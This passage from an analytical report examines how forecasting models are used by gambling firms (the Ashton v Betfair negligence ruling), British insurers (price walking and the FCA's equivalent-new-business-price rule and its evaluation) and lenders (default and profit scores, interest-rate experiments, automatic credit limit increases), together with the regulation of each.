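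An inquest heard in 2023 that Betfair's algorithm for predicting harm had rated Ashton a low-risk customer. That could mean that his betting looked ordinary, that the model was poor, or that Betfair had set the threshold for concern too high. To find out which, one would need to know how many customers with the same rating turned out to have a gambling problem. A low rating can also help the firm in a dispute, as a record that it checked and saw no cause for alarm, so a weak harm model may protect a firm better than having no model.

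Mr Justice Swift dismissed the claim on 13 November 2026. To win in negligence, the family had to show that Betfair owed Ashton a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that this caused the harm. Andrews (2026), in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care*, sets out the ruling for 3VB, a set of barristers' chambers whose members represented Betfair. The judge held that a betting firm has a duty only to prevent psychiatric injury that it could foresee. Such an injury would probably be foreseeable only in two situations:

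- the firm is on notice that a doctor has diagnosed the customer with gambling disorder; or
- the firm is on notice that the customer's behaviour is so extreme that it demonstrates a total lack of control.

The claim failed because the family had not proved that Ashton had gambling disorder, and because Betfair could not have foreseen the injury. The judge therefore did not need to rule on whether Betfair's conduct had caused the death. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) quotes Bethan Lloyd, a lawyer at the firm Wiggin, who also thinks the ruling matters mainly for its narrow view of what counts as knowledge on a firm's part.

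A harm model's output falls well short of the courts' standard. The models in the Quebec and French studies predict survey scores, and a high score is not a diagnosis. A betting firm will normally learn of a diagnosis only if the customer or a relative mentions it. Account data could reveal extreme behaviour, but most people with a gambling problem have not lost all control, and help is most useful before they do.

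The judge's main practical reason was that firms struggle to identify customers at risk. The French model's many false alarms partly support this. He also stressed personal autonomy, since adults are free to spend their money unwisely. But neither reason is a strong objection to leaving people off a marketing list, and the family's complaint was partly about targeting.

### Why a firm might prefer not to know

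If a firm has duties only towards customers it knows to be ill, it may be better off not finding out. The argument has four premises:

1. A firm is liable for failing to protect a customer only if it knows about the customer's disorder.
2. A harm model would give it that knowledge.
3. Once it knows, it must either restrict the customer and lose revenue, or do nothing and risk paying damages.
4. It faces no comparable cost for never having built the model.

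It follows that a firm which considers only its own costs will not build one.

An invented example shows how much the legal rule matters. A firm has 100 customers with a gambling disorder, and a perfect harm model would find them all. Restricting a customer costs the firm £400 in revenue. If it knows of a customer's disorder and does nothing, it has a 2% chance of having to pay £50,000, an expected cost of £1,000 per customer. The table leaves out the cost of building the model.

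| What the firm does | Cost if only actual knowledge counts | Cost if the firm is also liable for what it ought to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Builds no model | £0 | £100,000 |
| Builds a model and restricts the 100 customers | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Builds a model and does nothing | £100,000 | £100,000 |

If courts hold firms liable only for what they actually knew, the cheapest choice is to build no model. Building a model and using it becomes cheapest if firms are also liable for what they ought to have known. The right-hand column applies if courts always decide that the firm ought to have known. If they do so only in a share k of cases, having no model costs k × £100,000, and building one is cheaper only when k is above 0.4.

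False alarms make the model less attractive. If only a quarter of the customers it flags have a disorder, the firm must restrict 400 people to reach the 100 who do, at a cost of £160,000. This is more than it would pay in damages even if it lost every argument about what it ought to have known. The result could change again if the firm only stopped sending bonuses to those 400 customers and a court accepted this as enough. At £50 per customer, that would cost £20,000.

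The *Ashton* ruling supports the first premise fairly well but casts doubt on the second. If a firm is on notice only when it learns of a diagnosis or sees a total loss of control, a risk score of 0.3 or even 0.6 probably does not create a duty, so a British firm can build a harm model without adding much to its liability in negligence, though it also gains little by building one. A cautious lawyer might still advise against it, since a record of the firm scoring a customer at 0.95 and then sending him a bonus would look terrible in court.

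### What the firm ought to have known

The law usually deals with wilful ignorance by holding people responsible for what they ought to have known. British judges considered this approach in another Betfair case, in which Lee Gibson sued to recover £1.5 million in gambling losses. The Court of Appeal dismissed his claim on 8 December 2025. DLA Piper's *Gibson v Betfair* (2025) quotes the court as accepting that Betfair "neither knew nor ought to have known" that he was a problem gambler. The court therefore considered what Betfair ought to have known as well as what it actually knew.

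Gibson still lost, even though his illness was easier to prove than Ashton's. Experts for both sides agreed that he had a moderate gambling disorder, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). But he had given Betfair evidence of great wealth, seemed able to afford his losses, and hid his disorder. It is hard to blame a firm for believing a customer who sets out to mislead it. A harm model would have relied less on what Gibson said and more on how he bet, though large stakes from a rich customer could easily have made its prediction wrong.

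What a firm ought to have known also depends on what courts think a reasonable firm can detect. If most firms have poor models or none, each can say it did no worse than its competitors, and the standard may stay low as long as firms have reason to keep it low. Independent research could raise the standard by showing what firms can detect from ordinary account data, and a future claimant might use evidence like the Quebec study. In *Ashton*, however, the judge was more impressed by how hard detection is.

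### The Gambling Commission's rules

The fourth premise is wrong under British gambling regulation. The Gambling Commission, which licenses betting firms, requires online operators to monitor customers for signs of harm, including by tracking how much they spend, how long they gamble and how their behaviour changes. If an operator finds strong signs of harm, it must stop marketing to that customer and block new bonuses. These detailed rules took effect after Ashton's death. A firm that ignores them risks a fine or the loss of its licence, even if it can argue in court that it did not know about the harm.

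Ashton's family tried to connect these two systems by arguing that the regulator's rules created a duty of care, or at least showed how much care a firm should take. Mr Justice Swift rejected both arguments. As Andrews explains, the judge found that the regulator deals with a much wider range of harm than the law of negligence does, and that its rules are too imprecise to decide claims for damages. He also relied on section 24(8) of the Gambling Act 2005, which separates a breach of the regulator's codes from civil liability. Gibson also failed, having based part of his case on the same codes, as 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in "Landmark" Gambling Dispute* describes.

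Customers therefore depend on the Commission to enforce the duty to monitor. The Commission can examine a firm's whole system, which suits the problem better than a lawsuit about one person, and it can act before anybody is badly hurt. But its rules let each operator define what counts as a strong sign of harm. A firm that sets the threshold too high will have a monitoring system but find few customers to protect, and the Commission can discover this only by checking the customers the firm did not flag.

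## British insurers: charging more to customers forecast to stay

Until 2022, most British home and motor insurers forecast which customers were likely to renew and used the forecasts to charge them more. New customers got a discount, and those who stayed paid more each year even if they were no more likely to claim than before. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how these insurers treat their customers, calls this "price walking". Unlike DraftKings' promotions, which made money only by changing what customers did, price walking made the most money from customers who carried on as before.

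### How insurers set a renewal price

An insurance premium covers expected claims and the insurer's other expenses, plus a margin. In its interim report on home and motor insurance, *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that only one firm in its sample added the same margin to all its business.

Most of the other insurers set their margin using models that forecast customer behaviour. A conversion model estimates how many people will buy a policy at a given price, and a retention model how many customers will renew. A lifetime value model combines these forecasts with the expected income from extras, such as legal cover or interest on monthly payments, to estimate how much the insurer can afford to lose on a new customer. Insurers kept the models up to date by constantly testing small price changes.

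The pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 factors. Some, such as the policyholder's age or whether the house has a smoke detector, also help to forecast claims. The link to risk is less obvious for others, such as where customers shopped, which web browser they used and the time of day. A few insurers looked at whether the policy renewed automatically, and at least one charged higher margins if it did.

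A retention model is a churn model with the price as an input, so it can also work as an uplift model, estimating how much a higher price increases the chance that a customer leaves. Suppose two customers each cost £300 a year in claims and expenses, and each has a 9% chance of leaving at a premium of £370. The expected profit on each is 0.91 × £70 = £63.70. At a premium of £385, the first customer's chance of leaving rises to 10% and the second's to 30%. The expected profit rises to 0.90 × £85 = £76.50 on the first customer and falls to 0.70 × £85 = £59.50 on the second. An insurer that looks only at this year's profit therefore charges the first customer £385 and the second £370, although both cost the same to insure.

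### One customer through five renewals

In another invented example, a driver costs £300 to insure every year. Each year the driver stays, the insurer thinks they are less likely to leave.

| Policy year | Forecast chance of leaving | Cost to insurer | Premium | Insurer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | – | £300 | £270 | −£30 |
| First renewal | 30% | £300 | £300 | £0 |
| Second renewal | 24% | £300 | £325 | £25 |
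| Third renewal | 18% | £300 | £350 | £50 |
| Fourth renewal | 13% | £300 | £370 | £70 |
| Fifth renewal | 10% | £300 | £385 | £85 |

Over six years the driver pays £2,000 for cover that costs the insurer £1,800. Someone with the same risk who switched to a new insurer at £270 every year would pay £1,620.

The forecast raised the driver's premium but didn't change the driver's behaviour, since this driver would have renewed at £300 too. A rising premium, if it has any effect on behaviour, makes the driver more likely to leave, which the insurer doesn't want. The insurer is therefore exploiting the behaviour it expects, not steering it. Better forecasts make the driver worse off because they help the insurer charge closer to the highest price the driver will tolerate.

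Insurers told the FCA that they raised renewal prices mainly to recover losses on introductory discounts. In the example, the insurer has recovered its £30 by the third renewal, but the premium keeps rising. The FCA found that many firms kept raising prices after recovering their losses, although most capped how far a customer's price could rise above cost.

### What the FCA found

The FCA collected policy records for 2014 to 2018 from 24 insurers and brokers that set prices. The records covered over two million home policies and nearly four million motor policies. The FCA also surveyed more than 10,000 customers online and matched some of the answers to the records, so it could compare what people believed about their insurance with what they paid.

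The margin is the share of the premium left after expected claims, so comparing margins allows for differences in risk. After controlling for characteristics such as age, customers who had stayed more than ten years paid margins about 25 percentage points higher than new customers in motor insurance and 32 points higher in home insurance. For a typical motor risk, new customers paid an average of £285 and those who had stayed more than five years paid £370, according to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025).

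The FCA found that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion that year, about £200 each, by paying the market average for their risk. It defined a high price as one at least 50% above that average. About four million of these policyholders had home insurance and two million had motor insurance.

These figures measure price walking only roughly. The driver in the example would not count, because even £385 is less than 50% above any plausible average premium. Nearly half of the motor customers who paid high prices had been with their insurer for less than four years, so price walking was only part of the reason. Insurers would probably have recovered some of the £1.2 billion from other people, so customers as a whole would have gained less than that. The FCA found no evidence of excessive profits. Home insurers made about £25 per policy, including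 earnings from extras and investments, on an average premium of £231. Much of the money from loyal customers apparently went on discounts for new ones and on the £2.3 billion a year that the industry spent attracting them.

The customers who paid the most tended to know less about how the market worked. On average, 55% of home insurance customers gave survey answers suggesting that they might not know how competitive their price was, compared with as many as 69% of those on whom insurers made high margins. These high-margin customers were also more likely to prefer a brand they trusted and less comfortable buying financial products online. Older customers paid more mostly because they had stayed longer with their insurer.

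The FCA did not find that any of the four types of vulnerability it asked about was consistently more common among high payers than among other customers, though one in three high payers in the survey had at least one sign of vulnerability, such as poor health or little ability to absorb a financial shock. It did find that people with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins for combined buildings and contents insurance.

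The FCA found little sign that less informed customers got better prices when they joined. These customers were helping to pay for discounts that went to everyone new, including people who switched every year. Price walking would be less of a problem if insurers could identify inattentive customers before they joined, because insurers would then compete for them with larger discounts, and the later increases would only pay those discounts back.

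Of the home insurance customers surveyed, 87% thought it unfair to charge someone more after five years than a comparable new customer, but about 80% also thought it fair that people who shop around save money. Insurers can't easily satisfy both views, because someone has to pay for the savings.

### A limit on the price

The FCA considered three ways to restrict prices. It could limit increases at renewal, stop insurers from using certain factors, such as the likelihood of switching, or tie the renewal price to a benchmark. It chose the benchmark. Since 1 January 2022, an insurer may not charge renewing home or motor customers more than it would charge them if they were new. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), which contains the final rules, calls this benchmark the "equivalent new business price".

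The comparison applies within a sales channel, so a customer who bought online pays no more than a new customer buying online. When the FCA proposed the rule, it said insurers would remain free to set prices for new customers. Premiums can still rise at renewal if claims become more expensive across the market or the customer becomes riskier. Intelligent Insurer's *Uncertainty remains following FCA pricing review* (2021) quotes the requirement that insurers take account of risk information they acquire during the policy, such as a recent accident.

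The rule regulates the price and lets insurers keep their retention models. This is easier to enforce than a ban on using the likelihood of switching. An insurer can often approximate that likelihood from the customer's age, browser and choice of automatic renewal, and a regulator would have to work out whether a model with 400 factors was doing so. To check a price under the rule, the regulator only needs to know what the insurer would charge the same person as a new customer. The rule also makes a good forecast much less profitable, because an insurer can now raise the price for loyal customers only by raising it for new ones, who are comparing it with competitors' prices.

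The FCA's pricing measures included limits on insurers' use of price-optimisation techniques, according to *FCA pricing interventions shake up general insurance* (2021), a briefing by the consultancy PwC. The measures also made it easier to cancel automatic renewal and required a senior manager at each firm to confirm its compliance every year.

### The 2025 evaluation

The FCA's economists evaluated the rule after it had been in force for more than two years. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) used records from 2019 to March 2024 for about a tenth of the customers of 16 home and 13 motor firms. The FCA was assessing its own policy, although an outside economist reviewed the work. Average prices changed as follows.

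| Customers | 2019–2021 | 2022–March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers nearly halved, from £95 to £49. In motor insurance, new customers already paid £21 more than existing ones, and the difference grew to £109. Both changes are what one would expect if price walking declined. Existing motor customers are safer on average, partly because they have more driving experience, so insurers earned a higher margin on them when they paid nearly as much as new customers. Chan and colleagues also examined margins directly and found that they rose much less steeply with how long a customer had stayed.

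Changes in average prices do not show the effect of the rule alone. Lockdowns cut driving and motor claims in 2020 and 2021, and then the cost of parts and repairs rose sharply. The rule also applied to all insurers from the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

Chan and colleagues instead compared policies that insurers had price-walked heavily with policies that they had price-walked little or not at all. They grouped policies by insurer, broker, sales channel and type of cover. For each group g, they used data from 2021 to estimate

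margin = π_g × years with the insurer + effects of other characteristics.

If π_g is 0.03, the margin rises by three percentage points with each year that a customer stays. They then estimated

price = group effect + month effect + β × π_g × After,

where After is 1 for policies that began once the rule was in force and 0 for earlier ones. The group effect allows for lasting differences between groups, and the month effect removes changes that hit all groups equally, such as general inflation. If β is negative, prices fell more, or rose less, where price walking had been heavier.

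For motor insurance, β was −247. Chan and colleagues multiplied this by the fall in the average π (about 0.027, based on the published figures) and got a reduction of £6.63 per policy, a little over 1% of the average premium. Across 27.9 million policies, that is £185 million a year, or about £1.6 billion over ten years after discounting. The FCA had originally predicted £2.5 billion for motor insurance.

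The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of £0.68 to £12.59 per policy, or £163 million to £3.0 billion over ten years. The overall motor result was statistically significant only in the main version of the analysis, though it still pointed to lower prices when the FCA's economists removed fewer extreme prices, added controls such as age and area, or measured price walking more simply. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the interval suggests, because their calculation treated each π as known when it was itself an estimate.

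They found no significant effect on average home insurance prices. The rule may have had little effect there because a few large insurers hold more of the market and face less competition, or the effect may have been too small to detect. Both explanations are consistent with the narrower price gap between new and existing home customers, since a rule can change what each group pays without changing the average.

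The comparison could understate or overstate the rule's effect. Many insurers told the FCA that they had changed their prices before January 2022, which would make the measured effect too small. But an insurer forced to cut prices on one group of policies might have raised them on another where it had not price-walked, which would make the comparison group more expensive and the measured effect too large. Price comparison websites accounted for 42% of policies in the groups with above-average price walking but only 5% in the others, and prices on those sites may have been following a different trend even without the rule.

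### Do people who switch now pay more?

Critics objected from the start that new-customer discounts would disappear. Newton Media reported in October 2020 that industry commentators expected weaker competition and possibly worse results for consumers. The FCA accepted part of this, noting that younger people who shopped around regularly might face higher prices while older, loyal customers paid less.

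Suppose that under the rule the insurer in the example charges everyone £310 a year. Over six years, the loyal driver pays £1,860 instead of £2,000, a saving of £140. The driver who switched every year also pays £1,860, which is £240 more than the £1,620 they paid before. If there are two loyal drivers for every switcher, the three together save £40.

The switcher may make up some of the loss by saving time. In the FCA's 2019 survey, motor customers valued the effort of searching and switching at about £42 a year. Avoiding it at five renewals would be worth £210, nearly as much as the lost discounts. But the £42 figure comes from hypothetical questions, and people do not seem to be switching much less. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers who left their insurer fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor. Long-standing customers left less often, but newer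 ones left slightly more often.

The average prices support the first part of the objection. New motor customers paid 24% more after the rule and existing ones 5% more, and the gap in home insurance was wider. Inflation raised costs for both groups, so it does not easily explain the difference. Some of the difference could come from a change in who was buying, but the flatter margins suggest that insurers cut their discounts.

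It is less clear that switchers pay more because of the rule. When the FCA's economists ran their motor analysis on new customers alone, β was −614, compared with −320 for existing customers. Prices for new customers had therefore risen less on heavily price-walked policies, which should have had the largest discounts to lose. The result was similar for buildings-only and contents-only home insurance. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because if insurers reduced discounts on all their policies at once, the month effect would absorb the increase and the analysis would miss it. Price comparison websites could also explain the pattern. Both motor estimates are oddly larger in magnitude than the −247 for all motor customers, which may mean that the mix of new and existing customers also changed.

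Chan and colleagues' data can't show who gained from the rule, because they had records of policies but little information about customers' circumstances. The winners could include rich people who couldn't be bothered to shop around as well as people who struggled to do so. Poor households that had relied on introductory discounts could have lost out, along with keen bargain hunters. The strongest argument for the rule is that it ends a charge customers did not understand, since there is only modest evidence that it made insurance cheaper overall and almost none that it helped the poor.

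### Ways round the rule

Chan and colleagues describe two strategies that could preserve the old pattern. In brand cycling, an insurer runs several brands and launches one at a low price. Once that brand has enough customers, the insurer raises its price for everybody. Few new customers then join, but many existing ones stay, and the insurer offers the low price through another brand. A driver could still go from paying £270 to paying £385 this way, without ever paying more than a new customer of the same brand.

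In tiered pricing, the insurer launches a cheaper "bronze" version to attract new customers and renames the existing policy "silver" or "gold". The comparison site Go.Compare found that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since the rule took effect, though this may be because households short of money wanted cheaper cover. Chan and colleagues found that policies in their sample had not generally lost features, but a quarter of the sampled firms did not sell essentials policies. In motor insurance, the compulsory excess (the part of a claim that customers must pay themselves) rose, but the researchers could not tell whether the rule was the cause.

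An insurer can also forecast before the first sale that a customer won't compare prices, and charge that person £350 from the first year. At renewal it charges £350 again, the same price it would quote an identical new customer. Sales channels make this easier, because the rule does not stop an insurer from charging more by telephone than through a comparison website. Some of that difference is reasonable, since telephone customers cost more to serve. The FCA accepts that average margins can still be higher the longer customers have stayed, because those who chose a policy for something other than its price may pay more from the start and also stay longer.

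The FCA investigated firms whose figures looked suspicious and accepted many of their explanations. Most of the breaches it found were pricing errors, for which the firms compensated customers. A few came from misunderstandings of the rules, and the FCA found no evidence of deliberate avoidance. It judges brand and product strategies case by case. In June 2025 it began consulting on whether to drop the annual confirmation by senior managers. Insurers also had to report prices by how long customers had stayed, which should reveal ordinary price walking. Those reports are less useful for detecting brand cycling, because a brand's new and existing customers may be paying the same price at any one time.

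## Lenders: default forecasts that affect default

A lender's forecast that a borrower may default can make default more likely, because charging a risky borrower more makes the loan harder to repay. Lenders also forecast how much they will earn from each customer, and those forecasts can favour customers who stay in debt.

### Default scores and profit scores

A default score estimates the probability that a borrower won't repay, and a profit score estimates what the lender will earn from that borrower. Lenders can train both on the same records with different labels. *Improving Investment Suggestions for Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Lending* (2020), a study of loans funded by individual investors, used each loan's final status as one label and its rate of return as the other. Some loans that defaulted had returned more than some that were repaid, so the loans least likely to default were not always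 the most profitable.

On a credit card, profit depends heavily on whether the customer carries a balance from month to month. Advanzia Bank's *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (2025) sets out a formula that amounts to

expected profit = balance × [(1 − PD) × interest rate − PD × (1 − recovery rate)],

where PD is the probability of default and the recovery rate is the share of the debt that the lender gets back afterwards. In an invented example, three customers have cards with an interest rate of 20% a year, and the lender recovers 10% of any bad debt. The table leaves out purchases, fees and the lender's own costs.

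| Customer | Balance carried | PD | Expected interest | Expected loss | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the card every month | $0 | 1% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always owes $4,000 | $4,000 | 4% | $768 | $144 | $624 |
| Owes $4,000 and is close to default | $4,000 | 20% | $640 | $720 | −$80 |

The first customer ranks highest on a default score, and the second customer ranks highest on a profit score. The lender would earn even more from someone who never defaulted and never cleared the balance. That customer would pay $800 a year in interest, or $4,000 over five years, and still owe $4,000.

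The pattern is similar for American credit cards. In *Credit Card Profitability*, Adams, Bord and Katcher (2022) found that lending produced about 80% of card profits at 13 large banks, while late fees and similar charges produced another 16%. Customers who had carried a balance in each of the past 12 months held a fifth of the accounts and paid 72% of all the interest. They owed about $4,100 on average and paid $60 a month in interest, compared with 55 cents for customers who cleared their cards.

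Some researchers now train systems to maximise profit directly. In *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Alfonso-Sánchez, Solano and colleagues worked with data from a Latin American app company that had launched a credit card. They used reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The software chose whether to raise each customer's credit limit or leave it alone, and the reward was revenue minus provisions, the money a lender sets aside for expected defaults. *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* uses a similar objective over 24 months. The researchers trained both systems in simulations, and in both a borrower's hardship affects the reward only if it leads to missed payments.

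### How a forecast can cause a default

*Performative Prediction* (2020) uses the example of a loan default caused partly by a high interest rate to introduce the general problem of forecasts that change what they forecast.

Suppose someone borrows $10,000 for three years. The monthly payment is $332 at 12% a year and $425 at 30%. A borrower with $380 a month left after other bills can afford the loan only at the lower rate. If the bank's model puts this borrower in the high-risk group, the bank will charge 30% and the borrower will probably default.

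Higher rates can also change who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market in which safer borrowers are more sensitive to the cost of a loan. When the lender raises rates, more of these safer borrowers go elsewhere, so the remaining borrowers are riskier on average even though no individual's risk has changed.

As with DraftKings' bonuses, past records cannot easily show what the rate itself does, so somebody has to assign rates at random.

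### Karlan and Zinman's experiment in South Africa

In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) studied a South African lender that made small, short loans to the working poor, typically at about 200% a year. In 2003 the lender mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment histories. Of these, 5,028 applied and 4,348 received a loan.

The lender set three interest rates at random, within limits that depended on the client's risk category:

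- The offer rate appeared in the letter, so it could affect who applied.
- The contract rate was what the borrower actually paid. In 41% of cases it was lower than the offer rate, and borrowers learned this only after the lender had approved them.
- The future rate applied to later loans. The lender promised 47% of clients the same low rate for a year if they kept up their payments.

Borrowers who accepted the same offer rate but paid different contract rates should have been alike at the start, so a difference in their repayment shows the effect of the price. Borrowers who accepted different offer rates but paid the same contract rate show the effect of selection. Karlan and Zinman estimated all the effects together:

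default = α + β₁ × offer rate + β₂ × contract rate + β₃ × promise of a low future rate + controls.

The table gives their main estimates in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Interest rates are monthly.

| | Share of debt past due | Share of months in arrears | Loans in collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9 | 22 | 12 |
| Contract rate one point higher | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.3) | +0.1 (0.5) |
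| Promise of a low future rate | −1.9 (1.0) | −2.8 (1.1) | −2.5 (1.2) |
| Offer rate one point higher | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.2 (0.3) | +0.7 (0.5) |

The promise of cheap future loans clearly reduced default, by 13 to 21%. Selection may have played some part, but none of the estimates for the offer rate was statistically significant. The contract rate matters most for self-fulfilling default, but the evidence on it is weak. Only its effect on months in arrears was even marginally significant, and that estimate implies that cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point would reduce months in arrears by about 3%.

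One reason may be that the loans were so short. The median loan was 1,000 rand, about a third of a borrower's monthly income, and most loans lasted four months. If the lender charged interest on the declining balance, cutting the rate from 11.75% to 8.25% a month would have lowered the monthly payment from about 328 rand to 304, and few people default over a difference of 24 rand. The strong response to the promise also suggests that some borrowers who fell behind could have afforded to pay but didn't have enough reason to.

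### A larger experiment in Mexico

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on the effect of price. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 of its credit card customers to annual interest rates of 15, 25, 35 or 45% for 26 months from March 2007. Everyone already had the card, so the rate could not affect who signed up.

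About 19% of customers defaulted during the experiment, and cutting the interest rate from 45% to 15% reduced the default rate by 2.5 percentage points. The feedback therefore exists, but the effect is much smaller than the 8.6 points that regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted. The lower interest rate made no difference to defaults among the bank's newest customers, who defaulted most often.

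Losing a job affected default about seven times as much as the 30-point change in the interest rate did over the same 18 months. Castellanos and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of money involved, since each 1,000 pesos of lost cash flow raised default by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points whatever the cause. If so, a higher interest rate would raise default most where it adds a lot to the monthly payment, as on a large loan to someone with little money to spare.

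### Why a default does not prove the score right

Suppose the Mexican bank forecasts that 19% of a group of customers will default and charges them 45% interest. Going by the experiment, about 19% will default. If the bank instead forecasts 16.5% and charges the same customers 15%, about 16.5% will default. Either forecast will look perfectly calibrated, and the bank cannot tell from its own results that the other would also have come true.

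*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) makes the same point from the borrower's side. If a model predicted less risk, loans would be cheaper, and some people who had looked risky could repay them. A default that follows a high risk score therefore does not show whether the borrower would have defaulted on a cheaper loan.

In Mexico, most of the customers who defaulted at a 45% interest rate would apparently have defaulted at 15% as well. A default after a high score is therefore still some evidence that the borrower was risky, but it is much weaker evidence that the rate was justified.

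*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests that lenders could forecast default separately for each interest rate. A lender would estimate a borrower's risk of default at 12% and at 30%, for example, before choosing which rate to charge. These forecasts can still be wrong if borrowers change their behaviour to improve their scores.

Didi, the Chinese company best known for ride-hailing, has built a model for its loan business that estimates how the credit limit, interest rate and length of a loan affect each borrower. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Multi-Treatment-DML*. Random trials were too costly, so they used past loans and tried to correct for the company's practice of giving better terms to better borrowers. The model assumes that risk never falls when the limit or the rate rises, so its results are not independent evidence that higher rates cause defaults.

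Didi's system generates several offers for each user and selects the one with the highest estimated value to the lender over three months. In live tests, it increased cumulative profit by 10%. A lender with such a system can estimate how much extra risk a higher rate creates, and will still charge that rate if the additional interest exceeds the expected loss.

### Late fees and less-educated households

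A lender can also profit from customers who misjudge what a loan will cost. In *Do credit card companies screen for behavioural biases?*, Ru and Schoar (2020) analysed more than 1.3 million credit card offers mailed to American households between 1999 and 2016. They used software to read the letters and recorded each card's terms, where in the letter the terms appeared, the size of the type and how complicated the language was.

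More than 90% of the credit card offers that Ru and Schoar studied listed late fees, over-limit fees or penalty interest rates only on the back pages, usually in small type. Low introductory rates and rewards almost always appeared on the front in large type. Less-educated households received more offers that were cheap at first and expensive later, even after the researchers controlled for income, credit score, age and other characteristics. Compared with people who had not finished high school, households with a graduate degree were offered late fees 2% lower and were 11% less likely to receive a low introductory rate. Their annual fees, which customers can see before they sign up, were 11.7% higher.

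If some households want a card that is cheap now because they are short of money, card companies have good reason to advertise the later charges clearly to people comparing cards. Ru and Schoar also found that less-educated households more often received offers that were worse in every respect than another offer from the same bank at the same time. It is hard to see why a well-informed customer would choose such an offer.

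*Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (2016), an earlier version of the study, reports that companies offered cards with air miles mainly to the most educated customers, and that these cards relied much less on delayed charges.

When a state increased its unemployment insurance, its residents became safer borrowers because losing a job would cost them less. Card companies responded by offering low introductory rates 18.9% more often, raising late fees by 2.7%, and moving more of the unattractive terms to the back pages of their offers. The changes were larger for less-educated households. Fear of default had apparently been limiting companies' use of these tactics, since a customer who doesn't understand the charges may be unable to pay them.

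The study suggests that a better default forecast could sometimes hurt customers by showing a lender whom it can safely charge more. But a 2% difference in late fees is small, and the study covers offers, so it does not show who accepted them, what those customers eventually paid, or which forecasting models the companies used.

### The case for risk-based lending

Lenders and borrowers both want to avoid most defaults. In the invented card example, one default costs the lender $3,600, or four and a half years of that customer's interest payments. Nubank, the Brazilian bank whose default model was described earlier, calls choosing the right credit limit "both a business opportunity and a responsibility".

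Risk-based prices also widen access, because a lender that expects 20% of a group to default but can charge them only 10% will lose money on them and has little reason to lend. Starting with a small loan also widens access, because the lender risks little at first and learns from how the customer uses the credit. American cards for borrowers with poor credit scores start with an average limit of $700, which rises to $2,700 after five years (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2025, *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare*).

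However, risk explains only part of the price of credit. In *Credit Card Banking*, Drechsler, Jung and colleagues (2025) found that American credit card rates averaged 23%, while about 5% of borrowers defaulted. After operating costs, card lending earned a 6.8% return on assets, more than four times the banking sector's return, according to a fuller summary of the paper. Some of this return compensates investors for the risk that many borrowers will default at once in a recession, but the researchers estimate that card lending was still unusually profitable after accounting for that risk.

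### Automatic increases in credit limits

American banks raise the limit on about 12% of credit cards each year, and customers ask for only about a fifth of these increases. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) puts the additional credit at $160 billion a year. It uses regulatory data that cover more than 70% of the market and show whether the bank or the customer initiated each increase.

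In a typical quarter, banks raised the limits of almost 4% of customers who carried a balance but only 2% of those who always cleared their cards. Customers in the two groups obtained increases at their own request equally often, so a difference in their need for credit probably doesn't explain the gap. Banks were most likely to raise the limits of customers whose balances were between 30% and 70% of their limits. They were less likely to do so for customers with very high balances, as you would expect if they wanted borrowers who paid interest but were unlikely to default.

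The researchers could not see the banks' algorithms, but they found that at banks that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning more often in their annual reports, a larger share of customer debt was possible only because the bank had raised the customer's credit limit. This is weak evidence about the technology, since mentions in an annual report are a poor measure of how a bank sets limits.

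After a credit limit increase, debt rose by about 30% of the additional credit. A customer whose limit went up by $2,000 would typically owe about $600 more, which at 20% interest earns the bank another $120 a year. Banks may have raised limits for people who were about to borrow more anyway, but borrowing also rose in a randomised trial at a Turkish bank. According to Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues, customers in the trial borrowed an additional 0.11 lira in the first quarter for every lira added to their limit. Raising limits is a clearer case of steering than charging a high rate to a risky borrower, because the lender wants the additional borrowing but doesn't want the default.

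More credit can help a customer through unemployment or tempt them into debt they later regret. Bord and colleagues built a model of the American market with both kinds of customer. In their simulations, most credit increases went to people with poor self-control, because those people carried balances more often. This result depends on how they modelled self-control, which the bank data do not measure directly.

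### Rules on credit limits and affordability

Countries differ widely in whether a lender may raise a limit without a request. Bord and colleagues describe the following rules.

| Place | Increases that the customer did not request |
|---|---|
| United States | Allowed if the borrower can reasonably afford the payments |
| United Kingdom | Banned for customers who have been in persistent debt for at least 12 months |
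| Australia | Banned for all customers since 2018 |
| Canada, Singapore, New Zealand | Allowed only with the customer's consent |
| European Union | Member states had until 20 November 2026 to require the customer's approval or request |

American law requires lenders to give a reason when they cut a credit limit or reject a request for a higher one, but not when they raise a limit unprompted. The affordability rule covers all new credit, including these increases, but Bord and colleagues cite earlier research that found it rarely constrains lenders.

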